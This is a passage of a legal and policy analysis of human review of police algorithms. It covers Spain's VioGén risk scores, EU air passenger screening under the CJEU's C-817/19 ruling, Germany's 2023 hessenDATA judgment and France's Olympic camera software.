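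Gregory's account fits the majority's holding best, because the court ruled on the stop, not on how the officers came to be nearby. The court did not decide whether a personal risk score can supply reasonable suspicion. A score based on someone's own arrests is more individual than a neighborhood's crime rate, but it adds no fact about what that person is doing now. A court that followed *Curry* would probably want such a fact before allowing a stop. That would limit what police may do with a score without restricting the scoring itself, whereas the EU's AI Act bans certain crime predictions.

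### How VioGén works

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to assess the risk to women who report violence by a current or former partner. The greater danger with VioGén is that police will not protect a woman because her score is low, whereas in Pasco the danger was that deputies would show up at people's homes because of a high score. Police use VioGén everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. It covered about 92,000 active cases in 2024, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

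An officer interviews the woman, looks at other evidence and fills in a questionnaire. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, describes a version with 35 risk indicators, including escalating threats, substance abuse and whether the woman has recently told the man she wants to leave. Each indicator that is present adds a preset number of points, and the total determines which of five risk levels the case is assigned.

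| Level | Share of active cases, 2021 | Police reassess within |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 45.3% | not specified |
| Low | 41.8% | 60 days |
| Medium | 12.0% | 30 days |
| High | 0.8% | 7 days |
| Extreme | 0.02% | 72 hours |

Women at the lower risk levels mainly get follow-up calls. At higher levels, police may patrol near the woman's home, offer her a place in a shelter and track the man's movements. Women at extreme risk get round-the-clock protection. The officer also sends the form and the score to the prosecutors and judges who will handle the case, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

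The cutoffs between risk levels, and therefore a woman's rating, depend partly on how many women the police have the resources to protect. In an earlier version, the total score could range from 0 to about 77, with medium risk starting just above 21.9 and extreme risk just above 45.3. The designers set the lowest cutoff so that few women who would suffer more violence fell below it, but they also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources available.

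*Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) reports that the main scale in the version it analyzed predicted further violence of any severity, not the risk of homicide specifically. In 2019 the ministry added a separate homicide-risk scale, which flags cases for judges and prosecutors.

The officer may raise the risk level but not lower it. This is a sensible safeguard when the worst mistake is to leave a woman unprotected. But raising the level creates more work for colleagues, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

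### The killing near Seville

In September 2016, Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén then rated her risk as negligible. The next day she went to court with a swollen black eye and asked for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, he stabbed her to death in front of their children.

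On September 30, 2020, Spain's National High Court ordered the Interior Ministry to pay the family €180,000, Courthouse News reported. The court based the award on the state's liability for harm caused by its public services, not on data protection law or a rule about automated decisions. According to The Star, the court found that the state had failed to measure the risk adequately and provide enough protection.

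Spanish legal scholars have described the failure in two ways. Magro Servet (2021), in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*, treats it as defective control of the risk assessment, while Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, calls it an error of calculation. The difference could matter in a later case. Police might answer a claim of miscalculation by showing that the software added up the answers correctly, but a correct total would not excuse defective control, such as officers ignoring signs of greater danger. Magro Servet's description seems closer to what happened, since nobody appears to have shown that the arithmetic was wrong.

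The ministry had to pay even though a judge had also considered the danger and refused the order. The judge's review offered little independent protection because it relied on the same score. Other families may still find it hard to win, because a man determined to kill might have done so despite better protection. *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa* (Molina Sánchez, 2026) discusses the difficulty of proving that an authority's failure to act directly caused the harm.

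### How often officers keep the score

The best-known figure about VioGén is that officers keep its risk score 95 percent of the time. Eticas took this figure from a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona, so it predates both the killing near Seville and the 2019 questionnaire. Spanish officials gave The New York Times roughly the same figure in 2024, but the newspaper did not report what period it covered. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, attributes the figure to the Eticas audit and concludes that human oversight has become "a formality". But Eticas did not measure it, and the ministry never gave the group access to the system's data.

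Even if the 95 percent figure is still accurate, it is an imperfect measure of agreement because it can hide both officers' disagreement and their use of judgment. Under the current rule, an officer who thinks a score is too high has to keep it, and that counts as acceptance. An officer who thinks a score is too low can raise it, but could also return to the questionnaire and mark a doubtful indicator as present. The software would then produce a higher score, which the officer would appear to accept.

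Officers may also accept the score because it is usually good. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on VioGén, says the system helps inexperienced officers recognize danger. Isabel Espejo, who heads the National Police's family and women's unit in Málaga, called it "super-important" in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

The homicide figures give this reply some support, although critics usually cite them against the system. The New York Times found the scores of 98 women who were later killed, and 55 of them (56 percent) had been rated at negligible or low risk. (Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of assessed women killed since 2007, and the ministry has not released all their scores.) Those two levels contained 83 percent of active cases in 2024, so they should have had about 83 percent of the killings if the score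 were unrelated to the risk of being killed. On these numbers, women at the higher levels were roughly four times as likely to be killed as women at the two lowest.

The comparison is rough because the killings and the active cases come from different years. The ministry also points out that some women were killed more than a year after their first assessment or by a different partner. Protection probably also prevented some killings at the higher risk levels, which would make the score look less accurate than it was.

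But a score can be useful even if officers don't review it. About 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated at low risk have reported being harmed again. An officer who approved every such rating without reading the file would therefore seem right about nine times in ten, but would miss the errors that a reviewer is there to catch.

VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. Seven weeks later, in 2022, he killed her. She had been tired during the police interview and wanted to go home. Neighbors had heard her screams, but they told The New York Times that police never interviewed them. An officer who compared the score with her answers alone might have found nothing wrong with it, which suggests that a reviewer would need other evidence, such as neighbors' accounts, to catch a score that is too low.

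### Testing whether officers use their own judgment

Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences people's decisions, suggested that people should state their own decision before seeing the computer's. Having officers record a risk level first would also produce the most useful data. If their levels matched VioGén's 95 percent of the time, officers would be reaching the same result independently. If the two matched only 70 percent of the time, but officers still kept 95 percent of VioGén's scores after seeing them, the software would be changing many decisions. Some of those changes might be improvements, so the ministry would also have to track what happened to the women.

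The police could also test officers with realistic practice files, some with scores set too low on purpose. Officers who examined the evidence would raise more of those scores than of the correct ones. The results would be easier to interpret than those of real cases, where raising a score brings protection. If a woman then suffers no further violence, the officer may have overestimated the danger, or the protection may have worked.

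Eticas cites research by Estévez Mendoza reporting that officers relied more on the score when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. Unless the score also became more accurate during that period, they most likely did so because they had less time to question it. This is better evidence of nominal review than the 95 percent figure, but override rates from before and during the pandemic would make it stronger.

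Spanish law requires public bodies to arrange oversight, including audits, of automated administrative actions. According to Eticas, that rule covers only systems in which no human takes part, so an officer's approval exempts VioGén. Lynskey reads the EU's ban on solely automated decisions as also covering cases where people habitually defer to the system, which would make the ban harder to avoid. Data on how often officers agree with the system could not prove such deference alone, but the results of practice files or of decisions made without seeing the score could.

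### The 2025 version

The Spanish government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, after officials faced questions about whether the system worked, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Sanz Gallardo describes three main changes in the new version, VioGén 2. It has no "no risk" category (the level called negligible above). Officers must collect information about the woman's circumstances that a yes-or-no questionnaire can miss. The ministry also introduced personal protection plans and better coordination between agencies, so that a woman's protection depends less on her score.

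Removing the lowest category could have the largest immediate effect. That category held about 31,000 active cases in 2021. If they all moved to low risk, police would have to reassess each woman at least every 60 days, which could leave less time for each case unless more officers were added. Eticas found that the 2019 version already offered personal plans, so they are a smaller change than they sound.

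The wider interviews are the most promising change for human review, because they could give an officer a reason to disagree with the score based on information it doesn't already include. In Hemid's case, they might have revealed what the neighbors had heard. But none of the changes Sanz Gallardo lists requires officers to choose a risk level before they see VioGén's, or to explain why they kept VioGén's level.

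## Air passenger screening: Ligue des droits humains

A Spanish officer can raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it. In European Union air passenger screening, by contrast, most of the travelers the software flags turn out to be of no interest, and officials have to discard those hits before the police see them.

### From a booking to the police

The EU's 2016 PNR Directive requires airlines to share passenger name records (PNR), the files they keep on each booking. For flights between the EU and a non-EU country, airlines must send these records to the Passenger Information Unit, a government office in the member state where the flight lands or departs. Member states may also include flights within the EU. The records cover 19 kinds of data, including contact, payment and luggage details.

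Before the flight arrives or leaves, the unit's software checks every passenger, suspected or not. It compares their records with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with pre-set criteria that describe suspicious travel patterns. The Belgian Constitutional Court (2023) quotes an example from Belgian lawmakers that combines a country of departure or destination with how the passenger paid and when they booked. Such criteria are meant to find people the police don't yet know about.

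If either comparison produces a hit, Article 6 of the Directive requires the unit to review it individually "by non-automated means". The unit may pass the traveler's data to the police or another competent authority only after this review. Article 7 bars those authorities from basing a decision that seriously affects someone solely on the automated processing.

These rules are stricter than Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive because the review comes before the police hear about the traveler.

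### What the Court of Justice required in 2022

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's passenger data law in July 2017. Belgium lets associations challenge a law without an affected person taking part, as *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains. The judges therefore had no individual traveler's hit or reviewer's decision to examine.

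The Belgian Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them on June 21, 2022, in case C-817/19. The main issue was whether the system violated the rights to private life and data protection in Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter. The Court called the interference "undeniably serious" but upheld the Directive, provided that member states interpret it narrowly.

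In paragraph 106, the Court cited a European Commission working document (2020) reporting that individual review had found the software wrong about at least five of every six people it identified in 2018 and 2019. The Court still considered the system suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime, because the system had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. But the Court held in paragraph 124 that this suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people.

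The Court then set out what that verification involves:

- Reviewers may not pass on a hit unless they have something that can support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. They must also hold it back if they have reason to believe the result is discriminatory (paragraph 204).
- Member states must lay down "clear and precise rules" to guide the reviewers and keep their practice uniform (paragraph 205), and the unit needs objective criteria for judging a hit (paragraph 206).
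- The unit must document its processing, including the individual review, so that others can check whether it was lawful (paragraph 207).
- The police must take the reviewer's result into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's (paragraph 208).

The Court added in paragraph 180 that the unit must have enough staff and equipment for the work. It did not specify how long a review should take or what training a reviewer needs.

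Paragraph 204 is the part of the judgment most relevant to nominal review. It prohibits a European reviewer from forwarding a hit without any basis for reasonable suspicion, however long they spent on the file. Florida's Supreme Court did not specify how closely an officer must look at a camera image, so a driver there would have to argue that a careless click was not a decision. "Reasonable suspicion" in paragraph 204 is a term of EU law, and American rulings on police stops don't define it.

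### Six hundred hits

Suppose the software flags 600 travelers. At the reported error rate, at least 500 of those hits are wrong. Reviewers should discard them, leaving at most 100 people for the police to look at. The table shows what happens if reviewers miss some of the errors, assuming that exactly 500 hits are wrong and that reviewers pass on all 100 correct ones.

| Wrong hits that reviewers discard | Travelers passed to the police | Wrongly flagged travelers among them | Share wrongly flagged |
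|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 450 (90%) | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 400 (80%) | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 250 (50%) | 350 | 250 | 71% |
| None | 600 | 500 | 83% |

Reviewers who catch four out of five errors would still give the police a list on which half the people are there by mistake. If they approve everything, the list is no more accurate than the software's, but the police may be less careful with it because reviewers have confirmed it. In Denise Green's case, the police were less careful because they assumed that someone had checked the license plate.

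The police decide how to respond to a confirmed hit. Belgian lawmakers expected them to carry out a search or an arrest in some cases and to do nothing for the time being in others. A wrongly flagged traveler might therefore be pulled aside at the airport or never notice anything. The Court held that the screening may not restrict EU citizens' right to enter a member state beyond what free movement law already allows.

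A wrong hit may also affect how long the unit keeps a traveler's data. After the ruling, units must delete most passengers' records after six months, but they may keep a record for up to five years if objective material suggests that the passenger poses a risk of terrorism or serious crime. A hit that a reviewer has confirmed could presumably count as such material.

The five-in-six figure may be unreliable because it comes from the reviewers' own decisions. If they approved hits too readily, the software was even less accurate than that, and if they were too strict, they discarded some people who deserved a closer look. Even a correct hit means only that the person may be involved in a crime and that the authorities should examine the case further.

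The same figure is fairly good evidence that reviewers were not simply approving what they saw. They rejected at least 83 percent of the people flagged, compared with 30 to 35 percent of the images that reached the police in Aventura. But the rate has the same limits as Aventura's. One unit could still have approved nearly everything, and many of the rejections may have been easy, for example when a passenger shared a wanted person's name but not their date of birth.

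### Why the software may not rewrite its own criteria

The Directive allows the unit to compare passengers with "pre-determined" criteria. In paragraph 194, the Court of Justice concluded from this word that the unit may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment, including its criteria and their weights, "without human intervention or review".

In paragraph 195, the Court gave a second reason, which is more important for human review. It reasoned that because artificial intelligence is opaque, nobody may be able to understand why a program produced a particular hit. Using it could therefore make the individual review redundant. It could also deprive travelers of the effective remedy in court guaranteed by Article 47 of the Charter, since they could hardly show that a result was discriminatory without knowing what produced it.

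Human review fails when the reviewer can't see why a program flagged a passenger. If a rule flags passengers who pay cash for a one-way ticket on a certain route the day before departure, a reviewer can check each of those facts and may find that the airline recorded the payment wrongly. The reviewer can also look for an innocent explanation, such as a canceled flight that forced the passenger to rebook. If the program instead gives only a score of 93 out of 100, the reviewer has the booking but doesn't know which part of it affected the score. The score might depend on a data error or on something that closely correlates with ethnic origin, and the reviewer couldn't tell.

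That reviewer could still investigate the passenger from scratch. This would be a real review, but it would take much longer and would examine the passenger rather than how the program reached its result. Opacity matters less when the software compares names with a list of wanted people, because a reviewer can check someone's identity without knowing how the software works.

How the ruling applies is less clear for a model that learns from past data but stays fixed once it is in use, with a person approving every update. The wording of paragraph 194 doesn't seem to cover such a model, since it never changes without human intervention. But if nobody can explain the model's hits, the objection in paragraph 195 applies just as strongly. A unit using such a model would be safer if it could give the reviewer the reasons for each hit.

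The ruling interprets one directive, so its prohibition does not automatically extend to other police software. The Court's concern about effective remedies could still apply elsewhere. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on police data analysis in 2023 under the German constitution.

### Can reviewers rescue an inaccurate system?

EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argued in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that an error rate of five in six shows the system is unsuitable. In its view, the Court accepted the system anyway by relying on manual review.

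The Court answered that a measure can be suitable without being accurate, as long as it contributes to its aim. Screening does so if it identifies some dangerous passengers. The Court also required safeguards besides human review. It limited the databases to those on wanted or flagged people and objects. Criteria must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt, and units must revise them regularly, using past results to reduce false hits.

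This reasonably answers the legal question of suitability, but it doesn't establish that the reviews work. The Court was deciding whether a directive was valid, and its reasoning on suitability contains no findings about how any unit's staff did their checks. It also named no error rate that would be too high. The same argument could justify software that was wrong 99 times out of 100, as long as it sometimes found a dangerous passenger and staff were supposed to discard the false matches.

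Another criticism concerns the Court's method. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* argues that the Court curtailed almost all of the Directive's central features to save it, and that some of the new limits have no basis in the text. One example is the requirement in paragraph 210 that the authorities make sure a traveler can understand how the criteria work, so that the traveler can decide whether to go to court. The authorities don't necessarily have to reveal the criteria themselves. However, Article 6 expressly requires human review, and the Court mainly added detail about how to do it.

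The weakest part of the judgment is probably its reliance on reviewers to catch discrimination. The Directive forbids criteria based on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or health. The Court extended the ban to criteria that look neutral but put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. Reviewers must discard discriminatory results, and databases may list people only for objective and non-discriminatory reasons. EDRi doubted that police databases meet that standard.

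Even an honest reviewer would have trouble applying these rules, because indirect discrimination often shows only in the pattern across many hits. If a rule about a certain route mostly flags people of one ethnic origin, each hit looks correct on its own because the passenger did fly that route. Reviewers can't easily count hits by ethnic origin either, because the Directive bans the processing of passenger data that reveals it. They may also bring their own prejudices to the names and destinations they see.

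The Court's better reply is in paragraph 212. The unit's data protection officer and the national supervisory authority can inspect the criteria and the databases, so they can look for a pattern that no single file would show, though they may lack the data to measure it. A judge who hears a traveler's complaint must also be able to examine the criteria and the evidence. The traveler must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. But a traveler whom police search at an airport may never suspect that a booking pattern was the reason.

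### How Belgium applied the ruling

The Belgian Constitutional Court gave its final judgment, number 131/2023, on October 12, 2023. The Belgian law goes further than the Directive because it also covers international trains and buses. The court kept passenger screening in place but held that the law must be read as containing the Court of Justice's safeguards, including the bar on self-learning systems.

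Belgium's reviewers seem well qualified. The police, customs and the two intelligence services lend the unit staff, who work under its head. A three-person panel interviews candidates, who need at least three years of relevant experience and a security clearance. According to the law's drafters, only the service concerned can see a hit, and its seconded officer must validate it manually. A police officer therefore reviews the hits from police databases. The officer will know how to read the entry but may be reluctant to conclude that colleagues listed the wrong person.

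The unit has 24 hours to validate a hit, but this deadline does not guarantee that anyone spends much time reviewing the hit. An officer who received 100 hits in an eight-hour day would have less than five minutes for each.

The judgment demands less on rules for reviewers than it first appears to. Paragraph 205 of the EU ruling requires member states to lay down clear and precise rules. The Belgian court interpreted the review as one that follows such rules and left the unit to ensure this. An officer with a doubtful hit cannot look up a rule that exists only by interpretation. The unit may well have written instructions, but the court did not refer to any when it approved the arrangement.

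The court's reasoning on record-keeping was stronger. Belgian law requires the unit to keep a five-year log of who consulted a passenger's data, which data they saw, when and for what purpose, and the supervisory authority can ask to see it. The court considered this enough to satisfy paragraph 207. The log would show which officer handled a hit, but the law's list of minimum contents does not include the officer's reasons for confirming it. Without them, an inspector would struggle to check whether the officer had grounds for suspicion.

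Belgium also lets the unit store the result when a reviewer rejects a hit, so that the software doesn't flag the same person again by mistake. But the unit can keep the result only as long as it keeps the booking data behind it, which for most passengers is now six months. Someone who flies once a year and shares a suspect's name could therefore face the same false hit every time.

The Belgian Constitutional Court was much stricter about the human check on searches of stored records. Police and prosecutors sometimes ask the unit to run these searches, and the Court of Justice had ruled that a court or an independent authority must normally approve such requests first. According to the press release on the Belgian court's *Judgment 131/2023* (2023), neither the public prosecutor nor the customs officer who could authorize searches was independent. The court annulled the law to the extent that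 it named no independent body, and allowed the Data Protection Authority to approve requests until the legislature chose one. It also struck down the use of passenger data for general monitoring by the intelligence services.

These annulments took effect immediately, and the court left criminal judges to decide whether evidence from unlawful searches could be used. Judges can easily see from a law's text that it lacks an independent authority, and can strike it down for that reason. Careless validation of hits would show only in the unit's daily work, which the court was not asked to review because the Ligue had challenged the statute.

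### Slow changes elsewhere

Other governments have been slow to adapt. In a paper written after the ruling, the presidency of the Council of the European Union saw "strong operational reasons" to keep screening flights within the EU. In November 2022, members of the European Parliament worried that governments were trying to get around the judgment, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*. EU lawmakers have since adopted a regulation with criteria for choosing which internal flights to cover. These criteria determine whose data the software checks, but they don't settle how carefully someone must review the hits.

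The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, gives national authorities more guidance in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). The Board wants reviewers to check that a suspected offense is serious and has an objective link to air travel. An officer's "purely subjective expectation" is not enough. The Board also considers that the facts used to target travelers must themselves be capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion before any screening starts. On that reading, a unit would struggle to defend criteria that are wrong five times out of six, even if its reviewers are careful.

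In the same statement, the Board reported that some countries had begun to adapt but that in March 2025, almost three years after the ruling, there was still "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the member states.

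## Constitutional courts on police analytics: Germany and France

In air passenger screening, a reviewer checks the software's results before they reach the police. In the German state of Hesse, police officers search with the analysis software themselves, read the results and decide what to do about them. Although officers were involved throughout, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in February 2023 that the law authorizing the software's use gave the police too much power. The court based its ruling on the German constitution, the Basic Law, and not on the EU's ban on solely automated decisions.

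### What hessenDATA does

Hesse bought the Gotham software from the American company Palantir in 2017 and named its version hessenDATA. The platform automatically draws on three police databases, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (2023). One holds law enforcement records, one holds data kept for future investigations, and one is where officers record their daily cases. The police also analyze internal messages and the contents of seized phones.

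Suppose a detective enters the name of a burglary suspect. The software might show that the suspect's phone contains the number of a woman who once witnessed a traffic accident, and that she shares an address with a man whom police questioned about another burglary. A detective could have found this by hand, but only by thinking to check each set of records.

The case records matter most because they include people who reported a crime, witnessed one or were in an accident. Hesse's interior ministry told the court that nobody in these records was "uninvolved" in the police sense, since anyone the police had documented was involved in something.

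Section 25a of Hesse's police act (2018) and section 49 of Hamburg's police data act (2019) had nearly the same wording. Both allowed analysis in "justified individual cases", either to avert a danger or as a precaution against serious crimes that might happen later. The court ruled only on the precautionary power. Hesse relied on that power in about 12,000 of the 14,000 cases a year in which it used the platform, while Hamburg had never used its law.

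Neither law limited the data or the methods. Their wording would have allowed self-learning software or a program that scores how dangerous a person is. The court heard that the police did not use all of these options and were not meant to, but it judged the laws by what they permitted. Hamburg had tried to ensure that humans did the evaluation by replacing the word "analysis" with "interpretation", but the court saw no real difference between the words.

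### Why analysis needs its own justification

The complainants relied on the right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over their personal data. German law already generally limited police to using data for the purpose for which they had collected it, or for a new purpose of comparable weight.

The Federal Constitutional Court held that this restriction might not be enough, because it dates from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking, and the police could learn only what their staff had time to find. Software removes that limit and can assemble something close to a full profile of a person. The court therefore treated the analysis as a separate interference with the right, which needs its own justification even if the police obtained every record lawfully.

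In Florida, an officer who reviews camera images protects drivers by rejecting bad ones. When police used paper files, most people were protected because detectives never had time to look them up. A reviewer at the end of a hessenDATA search might catch a false connection but would not restore that protection, because the software would already have searched everyone's records.

### How serious the interference is

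How intrusive a search is depends on the data, the method and the kind of result. A search is more intrusive if it includes many people who are not under suspicion, or if it looks for statistical patterns instead of starting from known facts. Identifying dangerous places is less intrusive than assessing people, and a machine's rating of how dangerous someone is counts as especially intrusive.

The court also considered a search less intrusive if it is less automated, because an officer has to add files by hand for each analysis or because the software can perform only a fixed number of matching steps before a person intervenes. These limits would slow the software, and they give an officer a chance to stop a search that is becoming less relevant to the case.

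The severity then determines when the police may act:

| What the analysis can reveal | When police may use it |
|---|---|
| Detailed profiles, or other results that intrude seriously | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life or liberty |
| Less, because the law limits data and methods | An identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or protection of a particularly weighty interest without such a danger |
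| No more than officers could realistically find by hand | The ordinary rules on reusing police data |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts about the case, not just general experience with criminals. The facts must suggest what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and point to particular people. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowed the most serious kind of analysis without requiring an identifiable danger, so the court found their precautionary powers unconstitutional.

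### Safeguards for every analysis

The Federal Constitutional Court held in paragraph 109 that proportionality calls for transparency, legal protection and oversight, however intrusive the analysis is. The court considered it "essential" for effective oversight that the police's reasons for analyzing certain datasets to prevent certain crimes be written down in each individual case.

Independent data protection officers can share oversight with the police's own data protection officers, and they may use random checks. Such checks are manageable even for a busy platform. Checking one in fifty of Hesse's 14,000 annual cases would mean reading 280 files a year, or slightly more than one each working day.

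The written reasons concern the data that goes into the analysis. An officer would have to explain why accident witnesses' data belongs in a search for a serial burglar, but paragraph 109 does not require the officer to explain why they believed a connection the software reported. In the air passenger case, the EU's Court of Justice focused on the output instead. To check whether a detective had used independent judgment, an inspector would need a record of the reasons for both using the data and believing the result.

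If the software performs complex matching, the law must also contain safeguards against its high error rates. The state may, for example, have to monitor the software's performance over time. Police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards, since people may be unable to work out how such a system reached its results.

The court did not apply these standards to Hesse or Hamburg. It declined to examine the complainants' objections to the oversight rules because it found that they had not argued them in enough detail. The judgment therefore does not settle how detailed the written reasons must be or how many random checks are enough. It also does not decide whether police may paste the same two sentences into every file, though that would be hard to reconcile with "each individual case".

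### Extra rules for acting early

A legislature may let the police analyze data before an identifiable danger exists, but it must then make the analysis less intrusive. Several of the safeguards that bear most directly on human control apply only in this situation:

- The statute must expressly rule out self-learning systems and set basic limits on the degree of automation. A police force can't simply configure its platform cautiously.
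- Only specific, appropriately qualified officers may have access, and technical barriers must enforce this. The requirement falls away if the law allows only very limited data from the outset.
- Where the statute leaves details to the authorities, they must set general criteria for individual cases, document them reliably and publish them.

The court explained that publication matters because people seldom learn that the police have analyzed their data, so they rarely sue, and judges get few chances to clarify a vague law. Published criteria also give data protection officers something to compare the files with.

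Limiting access to qualified officers is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Hesse already limited hessenDATA to officers with special training, but 2,099 people had access. Training can help an officer recognize a doubtful connection, but it doesn't give the officer a reason not to run a search.

The court left open whether the statute must also limit data and methods if the police act only once there is an identifiable danger. Self-learning software might therefore be lawful then, provided it has the special safeguards. The EU ruling on air passenger screening, by contrast, prohibits software that changes its own criteria without human review.

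### The check that Hesse already had

Hesse's interior ministry said that police checked before every analysis whether the legal conditions were met. Officers had to be able to assume that someone had committed a listed serious crime and that similar crimes would follow.

This was not a real restriction, because officers did not study the facts of each crime. It emerged at the hearing that for whole fields of crime the police always assumed more offenses were coming, and that they routinely treated all the data on the platform as suitable for any case. Given the amount of data, the judges found it hard to imagine how anyone could assess each piece. They could not examine the practice more closely because Hesse had not published it.

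That comes close to a finding that the review was nominal, since for some crimes the police had decided the answer before an officer opened the file. But the decisive reason Hesse lost was that the check looked for a past crime that might be repeated, not for an identifiable danger, so even a careful officer would have been applying the wrong test.

The Federal Constitutional Court struck down Hamburg's precautionary power immediately but let Hesse keep using its own, under conditions, until September 30, 2023, at the latest. The court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) summarizes those conditions. Specific facts had to point to a particularly serious crime, and the particular circumstances had to suggest that similar crimes would endanger people's lives or safety, or the state itself. Police also had to confirm in writing, each time, that these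 conditions were met and that the data was specifically suitable. The last requirement addressed Hesse's habit of treating everything as useful, but it would be easy to satisfy with a stock phrase unless somebody read the explanations.

### New laws and new complaints

The ruling did not slow the spread of such software. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of federal and state legislation that followed. The court had explained in detail how a legislature can make analysis less intrusive, chiefly by choosing which data to include. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have used so little of this advice.

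The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights group that backed the original complaints, has challenged two of the newer laws. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* lists both cases as pending before the Federal Constitutional Court.

The first, 1 BvR 1557/24, concerns the law that Hesse passed after the 2023 ruling. GFF filed it in June 2024 and argues that the legislature left essential rules to the police. The case could show how much human control a statute must spell out. The 2023 ruling allowed authorities to settle technical details in published rules, so the dispute is likely to be about which rules count as technical details. In *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) gave the judges a hacker association's view of the system, including whether outsiders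 can audit it.

Hesse may have different software by the time the judges decide. Its Palantir license is due to expire in 2027, according to ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026). GFF's complaint is about the statute, so a change of vendor would not resolve it.

The other pending complaint, from July 2025, concerns Article 61a of Bavaria's police act. Bavaria's platform, VeRA, also runs on Gotham, and GFF says that the police used it for at least a year without a legal basis. In *Black box Palantir*, GFF objects that the police work without transparency, control mechanisms or protection against discrimination. The court has not yet assessed the complainant's claims.

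In February 2026 the court declined to hear a third complaint, which GFF had brought in 2022 against the police act of North Rhine-Westphalia. The state had extensively rewritten the law in late 2025. The police there may still use Gotham, but the court's refusal does not establish that the new law is constitutional.

More states want similar powers. In an expert statement on Lower Saxony's draft, Pfeffer (2026) called the proposed power extremely intrusive.

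### The federal drafts of 2026

Germany's federal government wants to give analysis powers to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. In April 2026, *Stellungnahme der Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte e.V* (2026) found that the interior ministry's drafts contained little about how officers should handle the results. The drafts did not restrict self-learning systems. They required the authorities to ensure that discriminatory algorithms neither develop nor come into use, but included no practical steps.

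To reduce automation bias, GFF wanted rules on how officers make decisions based on the software's results. It also asked for explanations of those results and for inspections at least every two years, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The case for inspections is strong, because the 2023 ruling treats oversight as necessary in every case. Whether the constitution requires a rule on automation bias is less clear, because the court demanded safeguards against error but declined to specify them.

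Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia have used police analytics platforms for years, but GFF notes that no reliable figures exist on how often they have helped solve cases. The share of suggested connections that officers discard, a figure like the rejection rates in Florida, would be more useful for judging human control.

A separate draft would add sections 98d and 98e to the Code of Criminal Procedure, extending biometric searches and data analysis to criminal investigations. In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, Brüning (2026) criticizes the draft for its low thresholds and for not requiring a judge's approval. Brüning is also concerned more broadly that the technology increasingly helps determine which patterns look suspicious and which investigations follow. A judge who approved a search in advance could test the grounds for it but would not see the results, so this safeguard would do little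 to stop an officer from later trusting a false connection.

Baack (2026, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*) reports that the drafts met heavy criticism when the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, gave them a first reading in July 2026. The text may have changed since GFF examined it in April, but at the end of August Rohrbach (2026, *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*) still found important questions about human control and legal protection unanswered. On October 20, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) described the powers as planned. If they become law, the EU's AI Act may add further duties, because such tools regularly count as high-risk AI, according to Pfeffer (2026, *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*).

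### France's camera software

France's Constitutional Council considered human control over a different kind of software, which scans camera images for signs of danger. A law passed for the 2024 Paris Olympics allowed the authorities to test it at large sports, leisure and cultural events. The law limited the software to detecting types of incidents chosen in advance, such as sudden crowd movements, and prohibited face recognition and automated links to other personal data.

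The Council upheld the experiment on May 17, 2023, in decision 2023-850 DC, partly because the law gave the software a limited role. An alert could only draw an operator's attention to something and could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. The Council also noted that the legislature had kept the software's development, use and any later changes under human control.

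The Council could not test that control in practice because it reviewed the law before it took effect and had no alerts to examine or operators to question. The German judges at least heard how officers had been using hessenDATA, and learned from this that some of the checks were generic.

A French operator can check the software's output more easily than a German detective can. If the software reports a crowd surge, the operator can look at the picture. To check a connection between two people in hessenDATA, a detective may have to open several files and find out where each entry came from. But the French rule that an alert may not justify a decision "by itself" is easy to satisfy, because an operator who sends a patrol after a one-second glance has still made the decision.

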